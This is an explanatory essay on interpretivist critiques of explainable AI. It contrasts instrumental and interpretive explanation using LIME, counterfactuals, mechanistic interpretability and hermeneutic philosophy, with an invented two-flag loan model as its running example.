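# Interpretivist critiques of explainable AI: instrumental and interpretive explanation

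## What is explainable AI, and what did "interpretation" mean before it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for making the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people. The need for it comes from machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to data and nobody writes out the rules the model follows. Lenders use such models to approve lines of credit, employers to filter job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people who build a model can often show that it predicts well without being able to say why it gave a particular answer.

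Interpretivist critics of XAI see an explanation of a model as an interpretation that someone makes for someone else in a particular setting, and they doubt that it simply reports a causal mechanism. Philosophy's long history of work on interpretation mostly predates computers. The critics draw on that history to distinguish instrumental explanation, which helps a person do something with a system, from interpretive explanation, which makes an output intelligible within a context of meanings and practices.

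In an invented example, a bank's model checks each loan application for two flags, low income and high existing debt. It refuses the loan if the applicant has both and approves it otherwise. One applicant has both flags, so the model refuses the loan. Real credit scoring uses more information. Lipton reported in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO's models use the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments and the debt ratio, among other things. But anyone can see the whole two-flag rule, so any disagreement about how to explain the refusal can't be due to hidden parts of the model.

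### Why a trained network is opaque

With a neural network, nobody can see the rule in this way, although every part of the network is open to view. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. Engineers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, but a learning algorithm sets the final weights. It starts from some initial values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs on the training data come closer to the right answers.

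*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns in the world the trained network encodes. Learning opacity means not knowing how the weights behaved during training, and it affects even designers with full access to the process.

Opacity in either sense differs from secrecy. Duede pointed out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that a network is fully transparent mathematically, since anyone who has its weights can inspect each one and compute with it, even if there are billions. But people generally cannot read the resulting expression in terms of the thing the network is about. In a simple linear regression, each number belongs to a named quantity such as income, so a reader can see how income bears on the result, whereas a weight deep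 inside a network usually belongs to no named quantity. Duede also draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who separates knowing which high-level rule a system follows from knowing how its parts carry out that rule. If a large network had learned the two-flag rule from past loans, a person with all its weights might know neither.

Looking at single neurons does not always help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, though researchers still disagree about how common this is.

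Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is dealing with it. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys left that phrase vague. Zednik takes a relevant element to be one that the agent can cite to explain another element or the output. For an engineer who has to repair a lending model, the relevant elements may be the weights, or patterns that the network has formed across many weights. A bank teller needs to know what goes into the income field and which output to pass on to the back office, so giving the teller the weights would not make the system any less opaque to them.

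Interpretivists can welcome this, but it does not by itself establish their conclusion. Even if different people need different facts about a system, those may all be plain facts about its mechanism.

### Four families of method

Most XAI methods produce post hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains a model's output after training. A common approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people can read instead. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains one output at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model.

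The procedure begins by redescribing the case in terms that a person can follow. For a text these might be the words in it, for a photograph the patches of similar pixels, and for the loan application the two flags. The program then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off some of these parts at random, and runs the original model on every copy. In the loan case, the model refuses the copies that keep both flags and approves the rest. Next, the program scores each copy by its closeness to the original case, so that closer copies count for more. Finally, it fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the parts, to the original model's outputs, and limits how many parts can have a nonzero weight. These weights are the explanation, and for the refused applicant they would be two numbers, both counting towards refusal.

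In symbols, let *f* be the original model, *x* the case and *g* a candidate surrogate. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood of *x*, π*ₓ* measures closeness to *x*, and Ω measures how complex *g* is. The last term is there for the sake of the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience, and that the limit on the number of parts could vary with how much a user can handle.

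LIME can reveal problems that a measure of accuracy misses. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held out from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

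They also acknowledged the limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches in the picture will explain the label, since the tone is everywhere. And if a model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The lending rule is a small example of this problem, because no weighted sum of the two flags matches the model exactly in all four possible cases.

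Feature attribution gives every input feature a number for its contribution to an output. LIME's weights have this form, so the families overlap. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, another widely used method, which assigns each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. For images, researchers often draw the numbers as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Barez and colleagues note that such methods identify which inputs matter but not how the model represents and uses them to produce its output.

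A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The refused applicant might hear, "If your income had not been low, the bank would have approved the loan." This is true, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed such explanations in connection with the European Union's data protection law. They intended them to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions.

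Mechanistic interpretability seeks the internal components and computations that cause a network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it studies the network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a component off or replacing its activity with activity recorded from another input. If a network had learned the lending rule, a researcher might find a component that becomes active only when both flags are present, switch it off, and check whether the refusal turns into an approval. This gives much stronger evidence about what happens inside the network than a surrogate can, but it takes far more work. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour.

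### "Interpretable" and "interpretive"

Computer scientists call work on many of these methods "interpretability" research. The term is easily confused with the philosophers' "interpretation", but the two words have separate histories. Statisticians were building readable models long before XAI, usually by limiting the model's complexity in advance. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a brief history of the field, research under the names "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" took off around 2015. A later survey with the same main title, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), argues that newcomers mistakenly treated the older field as part of XAI and blurred the difference between designing a readable model and explaining an unreadable one.

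The technical term "interpretability" has never had one settled meaning. Lipton found in 2016 that it had no formal definition and covered several ideas. Sometimes it meant transparency, which could mean that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model had an intuitive description, or that the training procedure was well understood. At other times it meant only that a model came with helpful post hoc explanations. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form.

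Scholars in the humanities use "interpretation" differently. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) describes interpreting a novel or a historical event as constructing an analysis of its meaning within its social or historical context. The two-flag rule is about as interpretable as a model can be, but a person who understands it perfectly well may still have no answer to the interpretive question of whether the refusal was ordinary prudence or another instance of a bank shutting out the poor.

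### Explaining nature and understanding meaning

The philosophical dispute began over the status of history and the other human sciences. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that natural scientists aim to explain (*erklären*) through causal laws, whereas the main task of scholars in the human sciences is to understand (*verstehen*) human life. He worked out the distinction in an 1894 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008). He wrote that people explain by intellect alone but understand "through the cooperation of all the powers of the mind", which for him included feeling and willing.

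Dilthey still allowed for causal explanation. When the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus attacked the essay, Dilthey replied that explanatory hypotheses had a place in psychology, but not in its descriptive foundations. Dilthey's idea of understanding changed in 1900. From then on, he held that looking inward is not enough even for understanding oneself, and that people reach reliable understanding by interpreting what human beings have put into the world, such as writings, gestures and deeds. The theory of such interpretation is hermeneutics, which had developed around texts, above all the Bible.

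In *Definition of Sociology* (1921), the sociologist Max Weber tied interpretation more closely to explanation, arguing that sociology interprets social action in order to explain it causally. A passer-by who sees a man chopping wood knows at once what he is doing. To know why, the passer-by has to place the act in a wider context of meaning. The man may be working for a wage, may need firewood, or may be working off a fit of rage. Any of these would make sense of the chopping, but Weber argued that even a clear interpretation is only a plausible hypothesis about the cause until someone has checked it against the course of events.

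Weber therefore asked for two kinds of adequacy. An account is adequate on the level of meaning when, by people's usual habits of thought, the parts of the conduct fit together into a recognisable whole. It is causally adequate when experience shows that events of this sort probably follow one another in this way. Weber's example was Gresham's law, on which people hoard coins worth more than their face value and spend the others. That is easy to understand as rational behaviour, but it took statistics on the disappearance of coins from circulation to show that people actually behave this way. Statistics are not enough on their own either. Weber called a regularity that nobody can make sense of "an incomprehensible statistical probability", however precisely it has been measured, and the phrase would also fit many accurate predictive models.

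Weber remarked that a machine has no meaning of its own and can be understood only through the purposes for which people make and use it. In the bank example, the model's number counts as a refusal because of what lenders and borrowers do with it, which does not imply that the model means anything by the number.

Hans-Georg Gadamer focused on the interpreter's own position in *Truth and Method* (1960). Readers need some idea of the whole text to understand a part, but they get that idea from the parts, so they have to begin with presuppositions and revise them as they read. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle. Following Martin Heidegger, Gadamer held that the presuppositions come from the reader's historical situation, which limits what the reader sees but also makes it possible to begin interpreting. Not every reading is equally good, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's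 *Hermeneutics* presents the tradition as requiring constant watchfulness for ways that prejudice distorts judgement.

Gadamer was writing about the humanities, so his ideas may not apply to explanations of physical or computational processes. Liu, in *On Scientific Explanation and Understanding* (2024), argues that they do, because natural scientists also work within a framework of shared assumptions, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. This argument allows that physicists work from a standpoint, but it hardly shows that a planet's motion has a meaning in the way a letter does.

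The twentieth-century French philosopher Paul Ricoeur objected to setting understanding and explanation against each other. *Paul Ricoeur's Hermeneutic Style* sums up his view in the motto "explain more to understand better". A reader starts with a rough grasp of what a text is about, analyses how it is put together, and then understands it better. In a passage reproduced in the University of Victoria's *Dialectic of Understanding and Explaining*, Ricoeur writes that understanding "precedes, accompanies, concludes, and thus envelops explanation", while explanation develops understanding analytically.

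If the same holds for the lending model, a person needs some understanding of loans and refusals before they can make sense of LIME's two weights. They can then use the weights to correct their initial idea. For example, an applicant who had blamed the refusal on low income alone could learn that their debt also counted.

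## What separates an instrumental explanation from an interpretive one?

An applicant who learns that their debt counted alongside their income can act on this, for example by paying off a credit card before applying again, but they may still wonder whether the bank treated them fairly. In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how XAI methods produce explanations, Zhong (2026) notes that people in this position want to know why the system decided as it did, whether the decision was fair, and what they could change to get a different outcome. The question of what to change calls for an instrumental explanation. The question of fairness calls at least partly for an interpretive one, because judging whether a refusal was fair requires some view of what lenders owe borrowers. The question of why the system decided as it did could call for either.

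An instrumental explanation is one that people judge by what it lets someone do, such as predict, debug, control or contest a system. For the refused loan, it might be: "The model refuses applications that have both flags, so if you clear either one, it will approve you." This explanation succeeds if applicants who hear it get loans more often than applicants who don't, even if they have no idea why a bank cares about debt.

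Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turned this sort of test into a measurement. They treat an explanation as a piece of information and value it by the improvement that people can expect from it on a specified decision task. In its simplest form, if *u* is the payoff from the decision, the value of an explanation *e* is

V(*e*) = E[*u* with *e*] − E[*u* without *e*]

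where E stands for the average over all the cases that might come up. They then separate what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve. Suppose, in an invented case, that each refused applicant can afford one step before reapplying, and that 60% choose a step that clears a flag when the bank tells them nothing. A perfect reasoner who knew the rule would choose correctly every time, so the upper limit is 100%, and 40 percentage points of possible improvement remain beyond what people already manage. If 75% of real applicants choose correctly once the bank has given them the rule, the explanation has a behavioural effect of 15 points. The bank would then do better to reword the explanation than to look for a more accurate one, since the rule is already exact and people are failing to use it.

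Instrumental explanations typically fail by working for one task or group but being misleading for another. Suppose the bank told everyone, falsely, that the model refuses anybody with high debt. Applicants with high debt and low income would pay off their debts and get their loans, so the explanation would work for them. But someone with high debt and a good income might never apply, even though the model would approve them.

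People judge an interpretive explanation by whether it makes an output intelligible within a context of meanings, reasons and practices. One such account of the refusal is that lenders see a person with a low income and existing debts as unable to carry another repayment, and that the bank was showing ordinary caution. A rival account is that the bank, like others in the town, turns away the people who most need credit. Both accounts are consistent with the same facts about the model, but they differ on what sort of act the refusal was. The facts relevant to that question are mostly outside the model, such as how the bank chose its flags and whether it offers smaller loans to the people it turns down.

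The success of an interpretive explanation is harder to judge. At a minimum, the details have to fit together in a way that someone who knows the practice can follow, which Weber called adequacy on the level of meaning. Finding out whether a given listener does follow it requires asking or watching them. As Zhong points out, two people may take different meanings from the same display, and making information about a model visible does not guarantee that anyone understands it. The typical failure is a convincing story about something that didn't happen. If the model had really refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, the story about caution would be just as easy to follow.

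### Earlier versions of the contrast

Writers in several fields have made similar distinctions between instrumental and interpretive explanation, using different words. The definitions above combine features of their versions.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew the broadest version of this distinction in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968). He argued that different kinds of inquiry serve different basic human interests. The natural sciences serve a technical interest in predicting and controlling things. The historical and interpretive sciences serve a "practical" interest, which sounds instrumental today, but by which he meant an interest in reaching and keeping mutual understanding. He added an emancipatory interest in freeing people from forms of power they have come to take for granted. An applicant with a technical interest in the refusal wants to know how to get approved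 next time, while one with a practical interest wants to reach an understanding with the bank about what it was doing. Habermas was writing about whole sciences, so his scheme applies only loosely to single explanations of software, but it does suggest that interpretation serves a need other than control.

In a 2021 report on explainability and interpretability, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew nearly the same distinction. It used "interpretations" for accounts that provide meaning in context and "explanations" for accounts that emphasise implementation. NIST reported that even experts prefer to rely on meaningful interpretations.

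Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, apply the word "interpretivist" to XAI methods themselves. They sort well-known methods by what their developers assumed about whether explanations exist independently of people and how far people can know them. In the group they call contemporary realist, developers assume that explanations exist outside the mind but that people can reach them only from some standpoint. The pragmatists in this group justify a method by how well it does at a task. The paperFplaces LIME in this group. In the interpretivist group, developers assume that explanations exist only in human minds and judge them by how well they match human understanding.

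One of their interpretivist examples is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which explains an image classifier's output *f*(*x*) by dividing it among the pixels, so that

*f*(*x*) ≈ Σ*ᵈ* *R*ᵈ

where *R*ᵈ is the share belonging to pixel *d*. Mattioli and colleagues class it as interpretivist because its inventors stipulated that an explanation is a sum of this kind, and because most of their experiments were meant to show that the resulting pictures looked right. Another method, HINT, uses maps made by people to adjust the network itself, so that its own saliency maps come to resemble theirs.

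This is a rather limited kind of interpretivism. Gadamer's reader has presuppositions but must be prepared to give them up, and a saliency map that always matches the viewer's expectations can't correct them. LIME was useful on the newsgroup classifier because no one expected the word "Posting" to matter. Mattioli and colleagues also accept that the boundaries between their groups are not always clear, and that a researcher could test LRP for its usefulness in a scientific field. The same picture would then be judged by both instrumental and interpretive standards, so the labels "instrumental" and "interpretive" describe how someone justifies a method better than they describe the method itself.

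### Functional understanding and surrogate models

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 article by the philosopher Andrés Páez, uses the words "instrumental" and "interpretative" with other meanings. It contrasts "functional or instrumental" understanding with the understanding that people get from interpretative models. "Interpretative" here has nothing to do with hermeneutics, and an interpretative model is a surrogate, such as a decision tree that imitates a neural network.

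Páez turns to surrogates because philosophers of science usually require a genuine explanation to contain only true statements, a condition known as factivity. Páez thinks nobody can meet this condition for the individual decisions of an opaque model, so XAI should aim at understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations, but travellers can rely on it because it has the right lines, stations and interchanges. A surrogate's falsehoods can be similarly harmless, provided its users know where it stops being reliable.

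The idea of functional understanding comes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A mechanistic account of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has closed, while a functional account is that its owner set it to wake her up. Páez says that functional understanding of an opaque model would cover the model's purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs, but considers this insufficient. A model may rely on patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future, and its past accuracy won't reveal this. Functional explanations also tend to follow users' preferences, which makes them prone to oversimplification. And if the model harms someone, a court can't assign blame when it knows only how often the model was right before.

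Páez also doubts that people can learn what a model would have done in other cases just by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, since they would be generalising from a few trials without a theory of how the model works. This objection is stronger for models with more input features. Under the two-flag rule, four trials are enough to test every possible application. Thirty yes-or-no features would allow more than a billion combinations, and a person who had tried a few hundred would be guessing about the rest.

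Still, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Páez counts LIME as a functional method because it ignores the computation inside the model, yet LIME also fits a surrogate, though only for one case at a time. The functional side also includes two different kinds of knowledge. Knowing which inputs go with which outputs is instrumental in the sense defined above. Knowing that the owner set the alarm to wake up is closer to interpretation, since it explains the beep by someone's purpose, much as Weber thought people understand machines. Páez's preferred alternative, a good surrogate, gives a person a much fuller grasp of the model but does not address whether the refusal was caution or exclusion.

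### Explanations as points of intervention

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, includes the social setting from the start. Yao relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. An explanation should then identify something a person could change to get the effect they want. Yao distinguishes four types of explanation by where that change would be made. The loan questions in this table are illustrations.

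| Yao's type | Subject | A question about the loan model | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Mechanism behind a particular output | Which flags produced this refusal? | The trained model |
| Expectation | General regularities in the model | Does it ever approve someone with both flags? | The model's architecture |
| Explication | A particular person's understanding | Can this applicant follow the account? | Wording and presentation |
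| Role | The model's place in society | Should a model be making this decision? | Regulation and human oversight |

The types depend on one another, and none can replace the rest. An explication has to rest on an accurate diagnosis, or it will leave the applicant with a clear but false understanding. But a diagnosis alone is not enough. Yao compares it to a crashed aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane shortly before the accident. Investigators also have to examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the operating rules, and address the concerns of the bereaved families in their report. Yao therefore recommends calling methods such as LIME and saliency maps "AI model diagnostics", so that people do not give them too much authority.

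Diagnostic and explication explanations resemble the instrumental and interpretive kinds, but Yao judges an explication by a psychological test, whether it produces understanding in a particular person, and holds that one can assess this separately from whether its content is true. A vivid but misleading comparison might pass that test. (The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used "explication" differently, to mean unfolding what an act means to the people involved.) The role type is closer to interpretive explanation, since it places a model among the expectations people have of lenders or doctors.

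Yao justifies all four types by the interventions they make possible, so the whole scheme is instrumental, including its social half. This fits many requests for explanation, but it fits the families in Yao's example less well, because an account of the crash would matter to them even if it didn't help them change anything.

### What people ultimately want

The most general instrumental view is Buchholz's 2023 means-end account of XAI. Its central idea, quoted in Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, is that XAI should provide instruments for explaining a given topic to a given stakeholder. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which method is best overall. LIME, for instance, is meant for a system's users, while counterfactual explanations are meant for the people whose data the system processes.

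Boge objects that this leaves out why the stakeholders want an explanation, and borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a warbler migrating on a particular day is the arrival of a mass of cold air. The ultimate causes are the lack of food in winter and the bird's genetic disposition. Similarly, the proximate aim of XAI may always be to explain some aspect of a model, while the ultimate aim varies with the setting and may have nothing to do with explanation.

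Boge suggests that in medicine, the ultimate aim may be for patients to consent to the most reliable treatment. He cites a conference where attendees had to imagine needing cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, or a robot, with a 2% risk, but they could ask no questions about the robot. All but one chose the human. In law, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible. Boge borrows an example in which an automated hiring system ranks an applicant named April last, possibly because she is a Black woman. A staff member who has an explanation that reveals this and rejects her anyway can be held accountable for the decision. In science, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon under study, such as the shape of a protein, and understanding the model is only a step towards that.

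The surgery example also shows the danger of judging explanations only by their ultimate aims. If all that matters is that patients accept the safer option, a soothing falsehood about the robot would work as well as the truth. The explanation in April's case has to meet stricter conditions. It has to identify what actually influenced the ranking, and the member of staff has to recognise that influence as discrimination, which takes some knowledge of what race has meant in hiring. A set of feature weights is little help to that person if they cannot see what the weights mean.

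### Kind and value

Discussions of XAI often confuse what kind of thing an explanation is with what it is good for. The terms "instrumental" and "interpretive" make this easy to do, since the first normally describes a thing's value and the second its kind.

On the first question, people disagree about whether an explanation reports something already in the model or is constructed by someone. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) takes the strong constructive position that interpretations emerge from a model's involvement with people, a context and the apparatus they use to interpret it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. An engineer could accept this position and still value explanations only as tools for finding bugs, while another could think that explanations report mechanical facts and want them out of curiosity.

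Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* is mainly about the value of interpretability. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar terms have no clear meaning for algorithms, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other things, such as fairness or privacy. Since there may be other ways to get those things, Krishnan recommends aiming at them directly. For example, a regulator who suspected the bank of discrimination could compare its refusal rates for two groups of applicants with similar repayment records, without explaining individual refusals. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

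In the same paper, Krishnan separately argues that a causal explanation differs in kind from a justification, because the causal path through a network does not map neatly onto a justification for its output. Someone who asks a person to defend an answer and is told which neurons fired has not been given a defense. If this is right, even a complete causal account of the refusal would not answer a request to justify it, whatever value the account or the justification has.

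The argument about value works only where people can state their goal without mentioning explanation, as they easily can with low error rates or equal treatment. But some people hold that the bank owes the applicant an explanation, and nothing else can substitute for that. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, defend a view of this sort, grounding XAI in moral duties and reciprocity. A bank could have audits that show no discrimination and an appeals process that corrects every mistake, yet never tell anyone why it refused them. Anyone who values explanations only for their effects on fairness and accuracy should find nothing missing. Those who think the bank still wrongs its applicants believe that explanation has another kind of value.

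### Can one explanation be both?

An interpretive explanation can also serve a purpose. Suppose the refused applicant writes to the bank: "You treat my debt as a sign that I can't manage money, but I took it on to pay for my training and have never missed a payment." The applicant is making a claim about what the debt means, but is also trying to overturn the decision, and may succeed. So the two kinds are better seen as two standards for judging explanations than as separate categories. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. Advice to clear either flag may get the applicant a loan without making sense of the refusal. A good history of how banks came to avoid poor customers may make sense of the refusal but not help anyone borrow.

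A defender of the means-end account could reply that making something intelligible is just another end, so interpretive explanation is a special case of the instrumental kind. This is hard to deny as a matter of definition, but it is difficult to apply, because a measure like that of Guo and colleagues requires the analyst to choose a payoff first. For an applicant deciding what to do before reapplying, the payoff is obvious. But when an applicant and a bank disagree about whether a refusal was caution or exclusion, they are partly disagreeing about whether fewer defaults or more credit for poor people would be the better result, so an analyst who chooses the payoff takes a side in their dispute.

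Interpretation also depends on instrumental work. Anyone who calls the refusal ordinary caution about debt is assuming that debt affected the decision, and the simplest way to check is to switch off the debt flag and run the model again. If the model still refused the loan, that interpretation would be wrong, even if it fitted how bankers usually behave.

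## Why would an explanation of a model be an interpretation and not a report of its mechanism?

Switching off the debt flag and running the model again yields a plain fact about the mechanism. A sceptic might conclude that explaining a model just means collecting facts like this, and that interpretation is something people can add afterwards if they want to. Interpretivists think interpretation enters much earlier. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

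1. A full causal record of a network explains nothing to anyone until someone selects something from it.
2. What they should select depends on a question, a contrast and an audience.
3. People also have to give the network's inputs and internal parts meanings that the numbers do not carry.
4. So an explanation always contains interpretation.

### From a causal record to an explanation

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, an email user who sees that a filter has marked a message as spam and wonders how it tells spam from other email. They accept that the filter's entire mathematical definition would be a correct answer, but they think it would not satisfy her. It might contain more numbers than a person can take in, and the numbers might not refer to anything she knows about.

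Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation, draws a related distinction between causal attribution and explanation. Causal attribution means extracting a chain of causes and displaying it to someone. That person may be able to work out an explanation from the chain, but Miller does not count displaying it as giving an explanation. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect a layperson to make sense of the chain for most AI models.

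Even the two-flag lending rule, which can be stated in full in one sentence, is explained selectively. That sentence leaves out a great deal, such as the computer that ran the rule and the meeting at which the bank chose the flags. Explanations outside computing are selective too. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) gives the example of the Challenger space shuttle. People explain its explosion by the failure of its O-ring seals and don't mention an astronaut's previous job. So the premise about selection holds, but it isn't specific to AI.

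Some philosophers would object to the words "to anyone". Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, point out that people use "explains" of facts ("the cold explains his sore throat"), of theories, and of people who explain things to each other. If the use for facts is basic, a network's weights explain the refusal whether or not anybody understands them, just as viruses explained sore throats before anyone had heard of viruses. Nyrup and Robinson treat the use for people as basic, so for them an explanation is a communicative act in which someone gives an audience information to help it understand something. This view suits XAI, which exists to make models understandable to people, but an interpretivist has to defend it to draw conclusions about explanation in general.

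### Question, contrast and audience

The best-known argument that explanation depends on context comes from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. In a passage that Ordish and colleagues quote, he calls explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context" and says that philosophers went wrong by looking only at how theories fit the facts. An explanation answers a question, so people have to judge it against that question, and they can use the same words to ask for different information on different occasions. Ordish and colleagues do not commit to this as a theory of all explanation, but they adopt its advice for medical AI, which is to find out why someone wants an explanation before offering one.

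They illustrate the point with a story from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about model interpretability). Lipton asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said he was full. That may explain why he threw the food instead of eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it instead of leaving it on the plate.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". Two of his main findings are that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil, and that they rarely expect a complete list of causes but pick out one or two. A foil makes it easier to choose those causes, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases.

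In the lending example, the explanation depends on the foil. If the applicant asks why the bank refused them but approved a neighbour with just as much debt and a good income, the answer is the applicant's low income. If they ask why the bank approved them last year, when they earned the same but had no debt, the answer is their debt. Both answers are true of the same model and the same refusal.

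Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some why-questions have no foil. People typically ask these "plain fact" questions out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and a good answer follows an unbroken chain of causes. If Van Bouwel and Weber are right, the premise should be only that selection often depends on a contrast. The argument can still hold with this weaker premise, because a curious person still has to choose which fact to ask about.

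The explanation needed also depends on the audience. In Zednik's lending example, the teller and the engineer need different facts, and Zednik sorts their needs by the questions that the neuroscientist David Marr asked about the brain. The teller asks what the system does, while engineers ask how it does this and sometimes where in the hardware. Applicants and regulators mostly ask why, which for Zednik means asking what features of the world the system is responding to. A regulator might want to know whether it has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with high risk. Zednik observes that people often answer such questions by "looking out" at the system's surroundings, although the term "black box" suggests looking inside.

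Nyrup and Robinson define a system as explainable to an audience, for a given purpose, to the extent that an explainer can give the audience the information they need to draw the inferences that purpose requires. For example, if Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, understanding it means being able to repair it.

Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. The model's predictions were correct for 88% of the patients in a validation set that included people from another hospital. It correctly predicted recovery for seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. Its developers called it interpretable, partly because it is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, including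 the patient's age and activity in known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier research. They would not assume that the same is true for a doctor deciding on treatment, who has to draw different inferences.

On the interpretivist account, an explanation's purpose comes from the conversation in which someone claims that a system is explainable, and it may differ from what the audience wants. People can therefore disagree about what the audience ought to be able to do. A bank might think that applicants need only enough information to reapply successfully, while a consumer group might think they should be able to challenge the rule itself. No fact about the model's weights could settle that dispute. This gives interpretivists a better reason to care about which facts people select for an explanation than the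 fact that explanations are shorter than causal records.

Some recent work goes further and describes explanation as something people do together. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) argue for treating it as interaction instead of the transfer of information. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) treats conversation as a way for people to make sense of a system, not just a way to present a finished explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) had already noted that people actively try to make sense of the explanatory material they receive, and advised developers to help them. But this is weak evidence that the content of an explanation is an interpretation. Travellers also have to make sense of a train timetable, and it still reports when the trains leave. Nyrup and colleagues themselves still count faithfulness to the model among the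 things that make an explanation good.

Considering the audience can also be a reason to seek causal explanations. According to *Explainable AI in healthcare*, the relevant information may differ greatly between patients, doctors and developers, but for many of them the relevant explanations are causal, and XAI methods often cannot provide these.

### Giving the numbers a meaning

Once someone has chosen which parts of a model to mention, they still have to describe them. Renftle and colleagues distinguish technical attributes, which exist only for machine learning, from interpreted attributes, which people can understand and talk about. The sender's domain and the number of words are interpreted attributes of an email. One technical attribute is a principal component, a single number that a program computes by combining many measurements to capture as much of the variation among emails as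 possible.

They call the step from technical to interpreted attributes "translation", and use versions of the spam filter to show that its difficulty varies widely. If the filter uses a single bit, which is 1 whenever the email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it uses a principal component that happens to correlate strongly with the word "money", a translation exists, but nobody knows it until they investigate. If the component doesn't correlate with anything people have a word for, no translation exists.

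The boundary between the two sorts of attribute also depends on the audience. A sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, is meaningful to a mail server administrator but may not be to Alice. Patches of similar pixels may be meaningful to a pathologist looking at tissue but not to an engineer working on self-driving cars.

Nyrup and Robinson show that a simple rule can be unintelligible. In their invented example, a system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and its developers discover that it predicts a jam whenever there is activity in a certain set of pixels. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule matches nothing in how people think about the city. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, people can understand the prediction and work out that roadworks might make it unreliable. If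 the pixels show a car park in another part of town, people know which place the system is monitoring but not why it should matter. To understand the rule, people may therefore need both a translation of the pixels into places and some knowledge of traffic.

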